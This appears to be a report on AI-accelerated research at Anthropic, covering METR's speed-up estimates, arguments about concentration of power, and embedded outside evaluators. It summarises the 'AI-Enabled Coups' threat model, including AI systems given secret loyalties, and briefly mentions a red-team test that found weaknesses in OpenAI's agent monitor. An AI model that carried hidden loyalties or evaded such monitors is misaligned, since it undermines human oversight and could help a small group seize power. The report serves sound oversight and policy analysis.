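No outside body publishes a regular series that could confirm either company's claims. Anthropic urged other developers to release similar figures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes the idea that these developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Until they do, nobody can tell whether 26% is high or low for a leading company.

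### How much faster the research has become

Anthropic's own estimates were fairly cautious at first. In August it believed AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling. The card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

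METR then estimated in November that the pace had roughly doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this estimate was based on scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

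The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, points out that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. An analyst who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. This is the clearest sign in the report that insiders could see a change in the trend before the public could.

However, the estimate depends heavily on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

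METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

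Tadepalli's equation from the first section illustrates the difference. With R&D compute held constant, the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55. Twelve times the labour would make progress only about four times as fast, since the extra researchers would have to share the same chips. To double the pace, AI would need to have the same effect as multiplying the research staff by 3.5.

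METR adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. By all these estimates, AI has sped up Anthropic's research, but a sustained doubling remains uncertain.

The exact pace matters under Anthropic's own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' November assessment, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached such a threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

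### The argument for concentration

People who expect automated research to concentrate power claim that a lead in AI research compounds, that a company safely ahead can keep its models internal, and that exclusive access to those models serves commercial, political or military ends.

Whether a lead compounds depends on how soon rivals get the same help from AI in their research. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another when its models become good enough to double its pace of research. If the rival's models reach that level two months later and double its pace too, the rival stays two months behind, but that gap now represents four months of progress at the old pace. If both companies later worked at ten times the old pace, the same two-month gap would represent twenty months of progress at the old pace.

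If the rival cannot speed up at all, perhaps because it lacks the compute to run enough agents, the lead grows every month by another month of progress at the old pace. After a year the leader would be 14 months ahead by that measure. In this case the compute divide widens the lead. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

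*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company.

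Interviewees mentioned three main reasons for keeping the models internal:

- In 12 interviews, they argued that a company would not want to help its competitors improve.
- In ten, they pointed to limited compute, because a chip that serves a customer cannot run an experiment. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries.
- In six, they expected companies to worry about security or copying. A company could train a large model, keep it, and sell only smaller models distilled from it.

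The study is better evidence about researchers' reasons than about how common each view is. The team invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. It used Claude to sort answers into categories, and one author developed the themes alone. According to the abstract, 17 of all 25 interviewees expected models with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That question is broader than whether a company would release a particular model, which may explain the higher figure. The interviews also took place before anyone outside Anthropic knew of Mythos or Model 2.

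Only six interviewees raised concentration of power as a concern, while 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Interviewees at frontier companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. They had more direct experience of recent progress, but people who believe in that path may also be more likely to join such companies.

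*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that exclusive access could become political power. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work instead. The three researchers describe three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into a system, and a small group could have sole access to the most capable models. That group might be far better at planning, hacking and developing weapons than anyone who tried to stop it.

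Automated research could widen the gap between the group's models and everyone else's. It would also reduce the number of employees who know about those models and could object or warn the public. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss systems far more capable than those of 2026, so the argument about political power remains a forecast. Commercial and military uses are less speculative. Anthropic already used Model 2 heavily for its own work without planning to sell it, and reportedly helped the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. But because Anthropic shared Mythos with the NSA, exclusive access belonged to a small group rather than to the company alone.

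A large lead could also make a company more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to halt dangerous work and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that was well ahead could slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

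### Why a leader may not stay ahead

The most common reason Field's interviewees gave for expecting public release, raised in ten interviews, was that companies need money to pay for their research. A start-up founder argued that holding back a model is expensive because laboratories have to raise another $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic had this incentive too, since it was preparing to sell shares while METR reviewed its research.

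Released models have also not given any company a lasting lead. The top position on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. In March 2026, four American companies were within 22 points of one another on a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, with a gap of that size, people would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time.

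These figures are strong evidence that a lead has not already compounded. They are weaker evidence about the future, because automated research sped up only recently and neither ranking includes companies' unreleased models. Some of the 17 changes may also have been smaller than the index's margin of error.

Staff and ideas also move between companies, and Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge of its methods would help others. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. If a few paragraphs could speed up rivals, Anthropic's advantage depends partly on secrecy, which is hard to maintain. But if using the same methods takes tens of thousands of agents,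 rivals also need the compute to run them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

States could compel a company to share its models or stop using them. In seven of the interviews, researchers thought that governments might prevent companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one expected the FBI to raid the companies. The US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can restrict a company's models. Under current disclosure laws, though, officials learn little about internal models. State control would also shift power to the government without spreading it more widely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company executives.

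### What would decide between the two views

Both sides can explain a single company's decision to hold back a single model. Their predictions differ more clearly over several generations of models.

| What to measure | If power is concentrating | If rivalry prevents it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from internal use to public release | Grows with each generation | Stays at a few months | Three to four months for Mythos-level models; no release planned for Model 2 |
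| Changes of leader, with internal models included | Become rare | Remain frequent | 17 changes on Epoch AI's index in 28 months, but not for internal models |
| When each company's research speeds up | The leader's speeds up long before its rivals' | All speed up within months of one another | One detailed outside assessment, at Anthropic |
| Where compute goes | A growing share to internal research | A stable or growing share to customers | At least 66% to training, research and internal use at Anthropic in early 2026, by an outside estimate |

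The third measure would be the most informative. METR or another body could assess several companies by the same method every few months. If the companies' research sped up at about the same time, a lead in automated research would probably not compound much. If only the leader's research sped up, researchers could check whether compute, staff or methods explained the difference.

Release times must be interpreted more carefully. A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous or too expensive to run, rather than to keep an advantage. Researchers would need to know how much the company used the model internally before releasing it. Outsiders cannot collect most of this information unless companies give them access.

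### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. He committed Anthropic to this immediately. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call, though The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) found it unclear how far the companies would go. OpenAI promised to adopt a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The companies that signed the White House accord later that month also promised outside evaluations.

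Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic fears leaks of that design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share the design when there is a strong reason.

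Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. These terms are considerably better than those for METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, so it does not show how much the public will learn under the new terms.

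Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system. At the bottom, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR had reached the top tier by mid-October. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and had started talks with Hugging Face.

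By early November, METR had reported much narrower work at OpenAI. Besides the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found several new weaknesses. This work is useful but falls short of the lasting access that OpenAI promised.

Anthropic chose its own evaluators and assigned each one to a tier. It compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot provide a similar check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke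 any authority it has.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the right to publish without approval partly answers him. METR also depends less on Anthropic's money than a paid auditor would. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from funders in six months. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, and six people can examine only a small fraction of the work of 30,000 agents.

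A law could make the access harder to withdraw. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Who appointed the evaluators would matter a great deal, because a company that could still choose them could prefer one that asked fewer questions. Evaluators assigned by a regulator would not risk losing their place over a critical report.
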